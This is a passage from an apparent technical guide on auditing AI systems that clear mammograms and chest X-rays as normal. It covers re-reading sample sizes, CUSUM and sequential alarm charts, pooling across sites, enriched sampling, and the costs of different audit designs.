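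Double re-reading may be worth the extra 3,000 readings because it needs fewer exams. The example site clears 18,100 exams in 15 months but needs more than two years to clear 33,000. Double re-reading would also produce fewer flags. Among cancer-free women at repeat screens in England, 4.2% were flagged by at least one reader. At that rate, 18,100 exams would produce about 770 flags, compared with about 1,000 from 33,000 single re-reads.

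Whether a second reader also reduces the low-prevalence effect is unclear. Becker and colleagues cite laboratory studies with opposite results.

### When the re-reader changes, not the AI

Changing the re-reader or taking the baseline from old reports can make the miss rate seem to rise or fall even when the AI has not changed.

*Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a small pilot, found a sensitivity of 72% among radiologists with up to ten years in their post and 53% among trainees. If such radiologists replaced trainees in an audit expected to find nine misses, the expected count would rise to about 12 and the false alarm rate would rise from 4% to 25%. If trainees replaced the radiologists instead, the power to detect a doubling would fall from 80% to 36%.

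The same reader's detection rate can also change over time. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 screen readers before and after they took a reading test. The median detection rate rose from 53 to 62 cancers per 10,000 exams for 28 of them and fell from 62 to 55 for the other 13. Some of this is chance, since the researchers grouped the readers by whether their rates rose or fell, but the changes are as large as one that auditors might blame on the AI.

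Readers may even become less cautious about calling an exam abnormal over time. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted images without feedback and, as one category became rarer, began to include doubtful cases in it. A re-reader who sees nothing but normal exams might start to flag trivial findings in the same way, although the effect did not appear reliably in search tasks. *Hip fracture or not* found that when fractures were rare, experts became more reluctant to report one and non-experts became less reluctant. In a team with both, some re-readers could therefore start to flag more exams and others fewer.

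A department can limit these problems by keeping the same re-readers and recording who read each exam. If re-readers are also finding more of the known positives when an alarm occurs, they have probably improved, which helps to explain the alarm. A more direct check is to mix cleared exams from the baseline period into the current list, so that the same people read both without knowing which is which.

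### Why an enriched list may change the reading

An enriched sample adds another difficulty, because re-readers may find a larger share of the misses in some strata than in others. In the AutoPap smear trial, re-readers did much better on the slides the machine had selected.

Suppose radiologists found 66% of the misses in the top tenth of AI scores and 27% of those elsewhere, as in that trial. In the worked example, the top tenth contains 60% of the misses but would account for 79% of those found. The weighted estimate would be 0.25 misses per 1,000 instead of 0.5, and the department would overestimate how much misses cluster near the threshold. If it then moved even more re-reads to the top tenth, it would be less likely to notice confident misses.

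The rarity of misses should not by itself cause such a large difference. Even in the top tenth, only 3 exams in 1,000 are misses, whereas half the women in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study had cancer. But exams near the threshold probably contain more scars, shadows and other harmless features that attract attention, and a re-reader who knows that their scores were near the threshold may look harder. The department should therefore shuffle all strata into one list and hide the scores. It should also insert known positives with both high and low scores, because a single value of *s* can't correct an estimate when re-readers detect misses better in one stratum than in another.

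## How soon would continuous re-reading raise the alarm?

At a site that clears 1,200 exams a month, radiologists would usually need about a year to notice that the miss rate had doubled, even if they re-read every cleared exam. In a national programme, they could notice in about five weeks by re-reading a tenth of the programme's cleared exams. A chart that updates after every re-read shortens the wait a little, but the rate at which misses turn up limits how quickly any method can detect the change.

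### From re-reads to months

A random sample needs 18,100 re-reads to detect a doubling of misses with 80% power, and a sample from the top tenth of AI scores needs 3,000 if misses double at every score. The next table converts these numbers to time. Its national programme clears 150,000 exams a month, which is realistic. Vara says German sites use its software for more than 250,000 screenings a month, and an AI that cleared 60% of those, about the share in the Córdoba trial, would clear 150,000.

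| Audit | Re-reads a month | Time to complete the sample | Extra misses by then if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example site, random 10% | 120 | 151 months | 90 |
| Example site, every cleared exam | 1,200 | 15 months | 9 |
| Example site, top tenth by AI score | 120 | 25 months | 15 |
| National programme, random 10% | 15,000 | 5 weeks | 90 |

At the same re-read percentage, the national programme completes its sample 125 times as fast as a single site. It also clears exams 125 times as fast, so in both cases about 90 more patients have a missed finding before the sample is complete. The percentage re-read therefore determines how many patients a failure affects before the audit can detect it.

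These times assume that the department knows at once whether a flagged exam is a true miss. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier that got worse while handling 300 cases a day. When the correct answers arrived a week late, the alarm lagged by several 1.7-day steps. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for the mental-health outcomes it modelled, the alarm never went off during the simulation. Waiting a month for a CT scan would add little to the 15 months of re-reads that a site needs, but would nearly double the national programme's five weeks.

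### Why a monthly test cannot simply be repeated

Few departments would wait 15 months to check their results. They could test each month's re-reads separately, but if each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

Because misses come in whole numbers, the example site can't set a monthly test's false-alarm rate at exactly 5%. If it re-read every exam, it would expect 0.6 misses in a normal month and would have to set the alarm at three misses to keep the rate below 5%. The site would then have a 24% chance of at least one false alarm each year, and only a 12% chance of detecting a doubled miss rate in any one month.

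Testing the running total instead doesn't solve the problem. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004) point out in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* that a hospital that applies a 5% test after every case indefinitely is bound to get a false alarm. They applied seven tests to 371 heart transplants at St George's Hospital in London, which had suspended its programme in 2000 because more patients seemed to be dying. Repeating two of the tests, each set at 5%, over the whole series raised the chance of a false alarm to 17% and 28%.

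By the end of the series, three of the seven tests indicated too many deaths. Poloniecki and colleagues warn that nobody can calculate the false alarm rate if the hospital chooses its test after seeing poor results. An audit team therefore has to choose its test and alarm limit before the first re-read.

Frequent false alarms also teach staff to ignore the system. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring cycles and found that the population stability index, a common measure of change in data, often gave false alarms in batches of fewer than about 200 samples. The example site's monthly 10% sample contains only 120 exams.

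### Testing after every re-read

The sequential probability ratio test lets a department check for a verdict after every re-read while keeping the overall false alarm rate under control. It keeps a running score that compares two explanations of the results: that the miss rate is still *p*₀ (0.5 per 1,000), or that it has risen to *p*₁ (1 per 1,000). *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives the points for each result:

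- A miss adds ln(*p*₁/*p*₀), which is ln 2, or 0.693.
- A clean re-read adds ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)], which is about −0.0005.

One miss is therefore offset by about 1,390 clean re-reads.

The test stops when the score reaches either of two limits. For 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the upper limit is ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77, which equals the points for four misses. At that score, the department raises the alarm. The lower limit is ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56, at which the department concludes that the rate has not doubled. A site would reach the lower limit if it found no misses in its first 3,100 re-reads.

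At these limits, the test has a false alarm rate of 4.0% and 80% power. It takes about 9,000 re-reads on average if the miss rate hasn't changed and 10,800 if it has doubled, compared with 18,100 for the fixed sample. It needs fewer re-reads on average because it stops early when the results are clear, but an ambiguous run can take longer than average.

*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a version of this test to 23,020 admissions for heart bypass surgery in Massachusetts, looking for hospitals where the odds of death were at least twice those expected. The test raised six alerts in 83 hospital-years, and the state's public reports identified five cases.

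However, the test ends once it reaches a decision, and the AI could get worse the next day. An audit that runs for years needs a method that never gives a final all-clear.

### The CUSUM chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, uses the same points but keeps the score from falling below zero, and its only limit is the one that triggers the alarm. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011) note that rare adverse events need this kind of cumulative monitoring rather than a routine yearly check.

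If the chart starts at zero and the first 2,000 re-reads are clean, the score stays at zero. A miss then raises it to 0.69, and 700 more clean re-reads lower it to 0.34. A second miss raises it to 1.04. If no other miss follows, the score returns to zero after another 2,070 re-reads. If misses keep coming faster than clean re-reads can offset them, the score climbs to the limit.

The floor at zero stops a good period from hiding a later failure. Without it, 10,000 clean re-reads would lower the score to −5, and more than seven misses would be needed to bring it back to zero. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, simulated six deaths in a row among surgical patients after 93 ordinary cases. Just after the deaths, every CUSUM chart was above its limit, compared with 32% of charts of a popular type that lets credit from good results build up.

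The limit determines how soon the alarm comes and how often false alarms occur. The next table gives exact averages for a chart that starts at zero, the starting point that takes longest to raise the alarm.

| Alarm limit | Re-reads to detect a doubling | Re-reads to a false alarm | Example site re-reading everything: doubling / false alarm | National programme re-reading 10%: doubling / false alarm |
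|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,000 | 40,000 | 6 months / 2.8 years | 2 weeks / 2.7 months |
| 3 | 11,800 | 137,000 | 10 months / 9.5 years | 3 weeks / 9 months |
| 4 | 16,900 | 414,000 | 14 months / 29 years | 5 weeks / 2.3 years |
| 5 | 22,000 | 1,180,000 | 18 months / 82 years | 6 weeks / 6.5 years |

Raising the limit by 1 roughly triples the time between false alarms but adds only about 5,000 re-reads to the delay. A single site might reasonably choose a limit of 3, since one false alarm in nine or ten years is tolerable. The national programme would have a false alarm every nine months at that limit, so a limit of 4 or 5 would suit it better.

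Results from surgery support these figures. Steiner and Woodall's chart, with a limit of 2.9, gave a false alarm about every 1,300 operations when 5% of patients died, or every 65 deaths. The audit chart, with a limit of 3, gives one about every 69 misses. Misses are a hundred times rarer than those deaths, so both true and false alarms take about a hundred times as many cases.

A department can also find its limit by simulation. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a program that simulates a hospital with unchanged performance and finds the limit that keeps the chance of a false alarm over a year to 5%. A limit usually can't give exactly the desired time between false alarms, because the score moves in jumps (*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, 2012).

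A CUSUM chart detects a rise in the miss rate sooner than repeated fixed samples do. Repeated samples of 18,100 re-reads would give false alarms about as rarely as a CUSUM with a limit of 4. But if the miss rate doubled partway through a sample, re-reads from before the change would dilute the rise, and detecting it would take about 23,000 re-reads on average, whereas the CUSUM takes at most 16,900.

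How often the chart raises false alarms depends on the accuracy of its baseline, though. The example site's 14 misses in 28,800 old exams are compatible with a true rate of 0.82 per 1,000. If that were the rate all along, a chart built for 0.5 with a limit of 4 would raise an alarm after about 31,000 re-reads on average instead of 414,000. The chart is also slow to detect small rises. Its score tends to climb only when misses exceed one per 1,390 re-reads, or 0.72 per 1,000, so a 40% rise would usually go unnoticed for a long time.

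### What pooling sites gains and hides

If an AI update doubles the miss rate everywhere, pooling results across sites detects it by far the fastest. A single one of the national programme's 125 sites, re-reading 10% of its own cleared exams, would take almost 12 years on average to detect the doubling with a limit of 4, while the pooled chart takes five weeks.

If only one site fails, the pooled chart is almost useless. Even a tenfold rise at one site would increase the national rate only from 0.5 to 0.54 per 1,000, well below the 0.72 at which the chart starts to climb. A separate chart for that site would detect the tenfold rise in about a year.

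The programme can run the pooled chart and the local charts on the same re-reads. At a limit of 4, the pooled chart would give a false alarm about every 28 months, and so would the 125 local charts combined, so running both would give one about every 14 months. That rate is manageable, but the programme should treat each alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a problem. England has run a national system of CUSUM charts for hospital deaths, with high limits. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* estimates that chance alone could have caused one in five of that system's alerts.

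An audit can also pool sites by equipment, since a fault may affect every machine with the same software. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected data on 498 British mammography machines. The machines were of seven models, and each model had two to seven versions of the workstation software in use. Image processing settings also varied. One model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, accounted for 126 machines and seven software versions.

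Suppose one software version produces a tenth of the national programme's cleared exams. Its chart would receive 1,500 re-reads a month and would detect a doubling in about 11 months and a tenfold rise in about one month. This is much faster than at any single site, but it requires the programme to record the software version for every exam. Combining several versions under one model name would again dilute a rise in any one of them.

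### Faster charts that do not count misses

Researchers have reported much shorter delays for imaging AI, but they tracked a measure that changes faster than the miss rate. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) tested a CUSUM chart on mammograms from a public American dataset. It detected a change in the test negativity rate, the share of exams the AI calls negative, within an average of 5 days, with 293 days between false alarms.

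The chart can use every exam the AI processes, without anyone re-reading them. The example site takes about 67 exams a day, and the AI clears 60% of them. That percentage varies by chance from day to day, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The change in the study was 1.5 standard deviations, which at this site would be a rise from 60% to 69% cleared.

By contrast, if radiologists re-read all 40 exams the site clears each day, they would find about one miss every 50 days. Doubling the miss rate would raise the average daily count of misses by only 0.14 standard deviations.

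Earlier work shows that a smaller change can take much longer to detect. In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (2024), Prathapan, Samala and colleagues applied a noise-reducing filter to mammograms. The filter shifted the AI's specificity, the share of cancer-free exams that it did not flag, by about 1.6 standard deviations, and the chart detected the shift in 3 days. In a separate simulation, a shift of 0.6 standard deviations took 26 days to detect. They tracked specificity because the dataset contained too few cancers.

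The filter raised specificity from 83.7% to 87.6%. An AI that clears more exams may also clear more cancers, so a chart of cleared exams should flag increases as well as decreases.

Such a chart can still miss the failure that the audit is meant to catch. In the first example of 10,000 exams, the fall in sensitivity that doubled the misses added only three exams to the 6,000 cleared. The chart is therefore useful alongside re-reading but cannot replace it.

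Two British studies tried this kind of monitoring in hospitals. In the London test of Google's mammography AI, Kelly and colleagues decided from data on 3,678 women that the AI was recalling too many. At a miss rate of 0.5 per 1,000, those women's exams would contain fewer than two misses, even if the AI had cleared them all. The mix of women also varied a lot from week to week, and the researchers warn that this makes changes hard to detect when cancer is rare.

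Luis and colleagues ran a separate chart for each finding that two chest X-ray products could report, to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI would flag it. The charts signalled changes in four findings, but the researchers did not correct for the number of charts, so some of the signals may be due to chance. At the second hospital trust, the system had deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the team extracted it. A department that charts the AI's misses has to keep its records for years.

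### Formal tests before and after deployment

Dolin and colleagues propose a sequence of tests instead of one continuous chart. The hospital first tests whether its patients or images have changed since before deployment. If they have, it tests whether the AI's performance has fallen by more than a preset tolerance, and then looks for the patient groups most affected.

Dolin and colleagues' performance test needs exams with known correct answers. To measure a decline, the hospital needs such exams from before and after deployment, with stable conditions within each period. Getting those answers for cleared exams still takes thousands of re-reads. They say that scarce labels and gradual decline are still open problems. They suggest repeated looks at the data as one way to reduce the number of labels needed, but give no schedule.

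The order of the tests is also risky here. A faulty AI update changes neither the patients nor the images, so the first test would not detect it. A hospital that tested performance only after the first test found a change would overlook the fault. It should therefore test the miss rate even if its patients and images seem unchanged.

### Charting misses from an enriched sample

In a CUSUM for an enriched sample, a clean re-read must score differently in each stratum. Steiner and Woodall's chart already allows for this because surgical patients differ in their risk of dying. If *p* is the baseline chance that an exam is a miss, and the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds, a clean re-read adds −ln(1 + *p*). A miss adds about 0.69 in every stratum.

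| Stratum in the worked example | Baseline misses per 1,000 | Clean re-reads that offset one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth of scores | 3.0 | 230 |
| Middle three tenths | 0.5 | 1,390 |
| Lowest six tenths | 0.083 | 8,300 |

The chart compares the misses found in each stratum with the number expected there, so the department can change how many exams it takes from each stratum without distorting the score. If the example site re-reads only the top tenth, at 120 exams a month, a chart with a limit of 3 detects an even doubling in about 16 months and gives a false alarm every 16 years. Re-reading every exam would detect the doubling in 10 months but require ten times the work.

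The department shouldn't multiply each miss by its sampling weight in this chart, because a single miss from a rarely sampled stratum would then dominate the chart.

Confident misses need their own chart. In the earlier example, the miss rate in the lowest stratum rose elevenfold. In a chart designed to detect that rise, each miss adds ln 11, or about 2.4, and each clean re-read subtracts about 0.0008. With a limit of 4, two misses within about 950 low-scoring re-reads would set off the alarm. This is similar to the separate alarm at two misses, but the chart can run indefinitely.

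Sampling weights are still necessary if the department wants a running estimate of the overall miss rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval isn't reliable if someone checks it every week and stops when it looks alarming. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that stays valid however often someone checks it. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes one for stratified audits. Before selecting each record, the auditor uses only earlier results to set every stratum's chance of selection. The auditor weights the new result by the inverse of its stratum's chance, so a result counts for more if its stratum was unlikely to be selected.

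Shekhar and Xu (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, developed a similar method for checking financial transactions with the help of AI predictions. Accurate predictions improve the method, and it gradually stops using those unrelated to the errors. But with so few misses, the interval would stay wide for years at a single site, so the chart is more useful for raising an alarm.

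### Extra re-reading after an update

A steady 10% sample spreads re-reads evenly over the year, but failures are probably more common after a new scanner, an AI update or a change in image processing. A department usually knows the date of such a change, so it can concentrate its re-reads in the weeks that follow.

The example site makes 1,440 re-reads a year if it samples 10% of AI-cleared exams. With the same number, it could instead re-read all 1,200 exams cleared in the month after an update and about 22 a month for the rest of the year. If three misses trigger the alarm, the month of full re-reading has a 2% chance of a false alarm, and it would detect a tenfold rise in the miss rate 94% of the time and a fivefold rise 58% of the time. At a steady 120 re-reads a month, a CUSUM with a limit of 4 would take about a year to detect the tenfold rise.

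Re-reading in that month would detect a doubling only 12% of the time, so a clean result doesn't prove the update was harmless. The 22 re-reads in each other month would also be almost useless for detecting an unexpected failure. If possible, a department should add the extra re-reads to its routine sample instead of taking them from it.

The re-reads from this month can go into the same CUSUM because the chart is updated per exam, not per day. The department can also start the chart at half its limit after an update, instead of at zero. With a limit of 4, this reduces the average number of re-reads needed to detect a doubling from 16,900 to 11,000, but there is a 9% chance of a false alarm before the score first returns to zero.

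When the alarm goes off, the cause may be the patients, the scanner, the re-reader or the AI. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that hospital staff, IT specialists, statisticians and the developer investigate together before deciding what to correct. The department can keep radiologists reading every exam during the investigation, which protects patients if the alarm is real.

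Before updating the AI, the department can run the new version on recent exams and have radiologists re-read only the exams that the new version would clear and the old one did not. This avoids waiting for new patients. It isn't possible with a new scanner, because there are no images of the same patients from both machines.

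## What does each design cost?

A random sample of 18,100 re-reads takes about 300 hours at a minute each, and following up what the re-readers flag could take another 240. That is a small workload for a national breast screening programme. A site where the AI clears 1,200 exams a month would lose all the reading time the AI had saved, or half of it if two radiologists used to read each exam.

### Reading times and fees

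In the German PRAIM study, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds reading each mammogram that the AI had tagged as normal, and half of these readings took 16 seconds or less (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*). The radiologists could see the tag, which may have made them faster than re-readers in an audit would be.

Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, found an average reading time of 41 seconds across 438,484 Norwegian mammogram readings. They rounded this up to a minute because some of the work happens outside the recorded time, and the mammogram calculations below also use a minute. Tomosynthesis, which images the breast in slices, takes much longer to read. In *A comparison of reading times*, a small study from 2012, four consultants took a median of 66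 seconds per case, compared with 17 seconds for ordinary mammograms.

Chest X-rays take even less time to read. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 13.1 seconds when the AI found nothing and the radiologist couldn't see its result. That figure excludes the slowest 12% of readings, so the true average is higher. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* reports a median of 14 seconds for health-check X-rays read without AI.

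Fees vary far more than reading times. The American fees below are what Medicare, the public insurer for older people, pays a doctor in 2026 to read the image (*CY2026 MPFS Final Rule Impact Tables 7xxxx series*). The British figure is a staffing cost from Hill and Roadevin's *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (2026). The French figure is the median fee for a second reading in the 2000s (*Deuxième lecture*).

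| Reading | Price each | 18,100 re-reads |
|---|---|---|
| Screening mammogram, US Medicare | $35.07 | $635,000 |
| Screening mammogram, UK staffing cost | £25.11 | £454,000 |
| Second reading of a mammogram, France | €4 | €72,000 |
| Chest X-ray with two views, US Medicare | $10.02 | $181,000 |

The British figure of £25.11 covers much more than a minute of a radiologist's time. Hill and Roadevin start from a radiologist's average salary of £113,962. Over the 1,260 working hours a year that Hovda and colleagues assume, that is about £1.50 a minute, so £25.11 would pay for 17 minutes. A hospital that can spare a salaried radiologist for 300 hours spends about £27,000 in salary, not £454,000. Few hospitals can spare one, since Britain has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs.

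### What the flags add

PRAIM also shows how much work re-reading creates for other people, because radiologists read all 262,055 exams that the AI had tagged as normal. They discussed 13,486 of them in consensus conferences, recalled 3,067 women, took biopsies from 168 and found 45 cancers, or about 300 conferences and 68 recalls for each cancer.

Re-readers like those in England would flag about 540 of the 18,100 exams. Hovda and colleagues allow five minutes and an average of 2.5 radiologists for each case discussed, so discussing the flagged exams would take 113 hours of radiologists' time. If adjudicators recall the same share of flagged women as in PRAIM (23%), about 123 women would return for tests. If each woman's tests take an hour of a radiologist's time, the total rises to roughly 540 hours, or more than two fifths of a working year.

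The allowance for adjudication is generous. De Vries and colleagues found that about 90% of second looks at AI-flagged mammograms in Aberdeen took a minute or less. If 2.5 radiologists spent a minute each on every flag, 540 flags would take 23 hours instead of 113. Recalls are harder to shorten, and in Britain they also cost £68 for an ultrasound and up to £400 for a biopsy.

Someone also has to draw the sample, hide the AI's result and track every flag. Hill and Roadevin put IT, governance and staff time for introducing and overseeing the AI at £3.89 per woman screened, but they don't give a separate figure for an audit. For the example site's 24,000 exams a year, that comes to about £93,000. Software to draw the sample costs about the same to write for one hospital as for ten, so small sites gain most from sharing it.

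### Four ways to spend two hours a month

Suppose the example site has two hours a month for re-reading, enough for 120 exams. It could draw the exams at random, re-read every exam in the top tenth of AI scores, split the 120 among the three strata by Neyman's rule, or draw half at random and half from the top tenth. The table uses the worked example, in which the top tenth holds 60% of the misses, and assumes the re-reader finds every miss.

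| Design | Re-reads per miss found | Misses found a year, out of 7.2 | Years to detect an even doubling | Years to detect a rise only among the lowest scores | Re-reads to measure the miss rate as precisely as 18,100 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 0.7 | 12.6 | 3.8 | 18,100 |
| Top tenth only | 333 | 4.3 | 2.1 | never | impossible |
| Neyman's rule | 870 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11,300 |
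| Half random, half top tenth | 570 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 16,500 |

The times are for 80% power. The fifth column assumes a separate alarm at two misses in the lowest stratum, the lowest-scoring 60% of exams, which adds about three percentage points to the false alarm rate. Random sampling detects a rise concentrated in that stratum sooner than an even doubling across all strata, because misses in the lowest stratum become eleven times as common.

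Neyman's rule needs the fewest re-reads to measure the overall miss rate, but at this budget that would take almost eight years. The half-and-half design is better for raising an alarm. It detects an even doubling of the miss rate two years sooner and takes only a few months longer to detect a rise among the lowest scores. It can also estimate the overall rate slightly more precisely than a random sample.

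Re-reading only the top tenth finds the most misses for the money. At £25.11 a reading, finding each miss costs about £8,400, compared with £50,000 with random sampling. But this design never re-reads the other nine tenths, which contain an average of 2.9 misses a year. The other three designs could in principle pick any cleared exam.

Higher-scoring exams may take longer to read, but probably not by enough to matter. For chest X-rays, Shin and colleagues found that each extra point on a 100-point abnormality score added 0.06 seconds of reading time. If every exam in the top tenth took twice as long to read, re-reading that tenth would still detect an even doubling in a third of the time random re-reading takes.

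French breast screening offers a check on the figure of 2,000 exams read per miss found. An experienced radiologist gives mammograms a second reading, which found 6.7% of the 15,959 cancers detected in 2009, according to Santé publique France. Screening detected 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women, so the second reading found one cancer for every 2,200 women screened. A human rather than an AI had cleared those exams, but the yield is close to that of a random audit at 0.5 misses per 1,000. The second reading cost about €8,800 in fees per cancer found, which France evidently thought worth paying.

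### How much of the saving is left?

When AI clearance replaces one reading per exam, as with chest X-rays, re-reading a tenth of cleared exams uses up a tenth of the readings saved. When it replaces two, as in European breast screening, the same audit uses up a twentieth. Reading time doesn't change these shares. Tomosynthesis, for example, roughly quadruples both the time the audit takes and the time the AI saves.

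The next table shows a year's costs at the example site at British prices. Hill and Roadevin include a licence fee of £2.02 per woman as well as the £3.89 for oversight. The site pays both for all 24,000 exams, including those the AI doesn't clear.

| | Clearance replaces one reading | Clearance replaces two |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the readings saved | £362,000 | £723,000 |
| Licence, IT and oversight (£142,000) | 39% of the saving | 20% |
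| Re-reading a tenth (£36,000) | 10% | 5% |
| Re-reading half (£181,000) | 50% | 25% |
| Re-reading everything (£362,000) | 100% | 50% |

If AI replaced one reading and the site then re-read everything, the site would lose £142,000 a year. If AI replaced two readings, the site would still save money, but it would in effect have switched from double reading to single reading with AI.

AI can save less time than the drop in readings suggests. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, replacing the second of two readers with AI cut reading time by 32%, not by half. In the AITIC trial, the AI strategy cut readings by 63.6% but raised the recall rate by 14.8%, according to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer. ScreenPoint Medical gives the recall rates as 4.8% without AI and 5.5% with it, or 7 more recalls per 1,000 women. If each recall takes an hour, the extra recalls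 use a third of the 21 hours AI saved on reading. Re-reading a tenth of the cleared exams would take about one more hour.

### How many exams must a site clear?

To detect a doubling within a year, a site has to clear at least as many exams in that year as the sample requires. At 0.5 misses per 1,000, that means about 1,500 a month. Below that volume, a site can re-read everything and still have to wait more than a year. The threshold depends heavily on what counts as a miss:

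| Misses per 1,000 at baseline | Cleared exams a month below which re-reading all is not enough | Cleared exams a month at which re-reading a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 15,100 |
| 1 | 760 | 7,600 |
| 3 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 15 | 50 | 500 |

If the re-reader finds only 55% of the misses, the 1,500 becomes 2,700. If the site re-reads only the top tenth of exams by AI score, it becomes about 2,500. A site that is too small has to join others, wait longer or settle for detecting only larger rises.

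### The price of waiting

A slower audit is cheaper, but more patients go home with a missed finding before the alarm. With an alarm limit of 4, a CUSUM chart needs an average of 16,900 re-reads to detect a doubling from 0.5 per 1,000. If a department re-reads a share *f* of its cleared exams, it clears 16,900/*f* exams in that time, and

extra misses before the alarm = 0.0005 × 16,900/*f* = 8.5/*f*.

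The cost and the wait, however, depend on the size of the site:

| Share re-read | Extra misses before the alarm | Example site: re-reads a year / wait | National programme: re-reads a year / wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 850 | 144 / over a century | 18,000 / 11 months |
| 10% | 85 | 1,440 / 12 years | 180,000 / 5 weeks |
| 50% | 17 | 7,200 / 28 months | 900,000 / 1 week |
| 100% | 8.5 | 14,400 / 14 months | 1.8 million / 3 days |

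How much should a department re-read? Suppose the miss rate doubles *r* times a year, and the department would spend *h* re-reads to spare one patient a miss. If it clears *N* exams a year, its yearly cost, counted in re-reads, is *fN* + 8.5*rh*/*f*. The first term is the reading and the second is the harm from delay. The total is lowest when

*f* = √(8.5*rh*/*N*).

If a failure occurs every five years and sparing one patient a missed finding is worth 1,000 re-reads, the example site should re-read 34% of its cleared exams and the national programme 3%. The site would wait more than three years for an alarm, and about 25 extra patients would have a missed finding in that time. The programme would wait less than four months, but about 280 extra patients would have one. Nobody knows how often such failures happen, but the share depends on the square root of their frequency, so a guess that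 is wrong by a factor of four changes the share only by a factor of two. The formula also omits the benefit of misses that re-readers catch along the way. Counting those at the same value would raise both shares by about 40%.

False alarms also create work. If one sent the national programme back to double reading for a month, its radiologists would have to read 150,000 exams twice. Those 300,000 readings are more than they would do in a year and a half of re-reading a tenth of cleared exams. Raising the alarm limit from 4 to 5 would make false alarms rarer, but if the programme re-reads a tenth, about 25 more findings would be missed before a true alarm. A programme that can investigate for a week before it switches anything off may not need the higher limit.

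### A small hospital clearing chest X-rays

Vasilev and colleagues found that AI cleared 42.3% of chest X-rays on average across studies, and 54.8% in the large Moscow study. At those rates, a hospital where AI clears 1,200 chest X-rays a month takes between 2,200 and 2,800 in total. If the hospital counts missed findings that call for action, at about 3 per 1,000, it needs 3,020 random re-reads to detect a doubling of the miss rate. Spread over a year, at 13 seconds each, that adds up to less than an hour a month.

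A random sample suits this hospital. If its misses clustered as in the worked example, re-reading only the highest-scoring tenth of exams would take about 500 re-reads instead of 3,020. That would save only about nine hours of work, too little to justify ignoring low-scoring exams. A hospital that pays by the exam has a stronger case for enrichment, because it would save $25,000 at Medicare's rate.

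Follow-up could cost more than the re-reads. If re-readers flagged 14% of the exams, as Kaviani and colleagues' radiologists did, they would flag about 420. Giving each of those patients a chest CT at Medicare's rate of $132.60 would cost about $56,000, nearly twice the $30,000 for the re-reads. Comparing the flagged exams with earlier images first should resolve many of the flags for much less.

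The choice depends most on how the hospital defines a miss. If it counted only findings as rare as 0.5 per 1,000, it could not run a useful audit on its own.

### A regional breast screening network

Ten sites of the example's size together clear 144,000 mammograms a year, about as many as Norway would if an AI cleared 60% of its exams. At 0.5 misses per 1,000, the network could do 12,000 re-reads a year, which would take 200 hours and use about 4% of the readings saved.

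If these exams were drawn entirely at random, the audit would take 18 months to detect a doubling spread evenly across scores and about five months to detect a rise confined to the lowest scores. If half were drawn at random and half from the top tenth of scores, it would take about five months to detect the even doubling and eleven months to detect the rise in the lowest scores. The second design suits the network better because it can detect either kind of failure within a year.

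The half-and-half design's advantage depends on misses clustering near the threshold. On one image set that Fogliato and colleagues tested, stratifying saved nothing, so the network can't assume its scores will help. If the network's misses followed the pattern in Norwegian exams with scores of 1 to 7, the half-and-half design would take 13 months to detect an even doubling. A fully random sample would then be simpler and not much slower.

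### A national breast screening programme

A programme that clears 1.8 million mammograms a year can re-read a random 3% of them, or 54,000. This takes 900 hours and uses 1.5% of the readings saved. At £25.11 each, the re-reads cost £1.4 million, compared with £90 million for the readings that the AI replaced. The re-reads provide a full sample of 18,100 every four months, which can be used to estimate the overall miss rate without assuming where the misses are.

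With this many exams, the programme doesn't need enrichment. Even if misses clustered as in the worked example, Neyman's rule would save only about 340 hours of reading a year.

Re-reading a random 3% of cleared exams is enough only if failures affect all scanners and software versions at once. If one software version produces a tenth of the cleared exams and is the only one that fails, its own chart gets 450 re-reads a month and takes about three years to detect a doubling. A programme that expects most failures to be of this kind should keep the random sample and re-read a much larger share of the exams from each new scanner model or software version during its first months.
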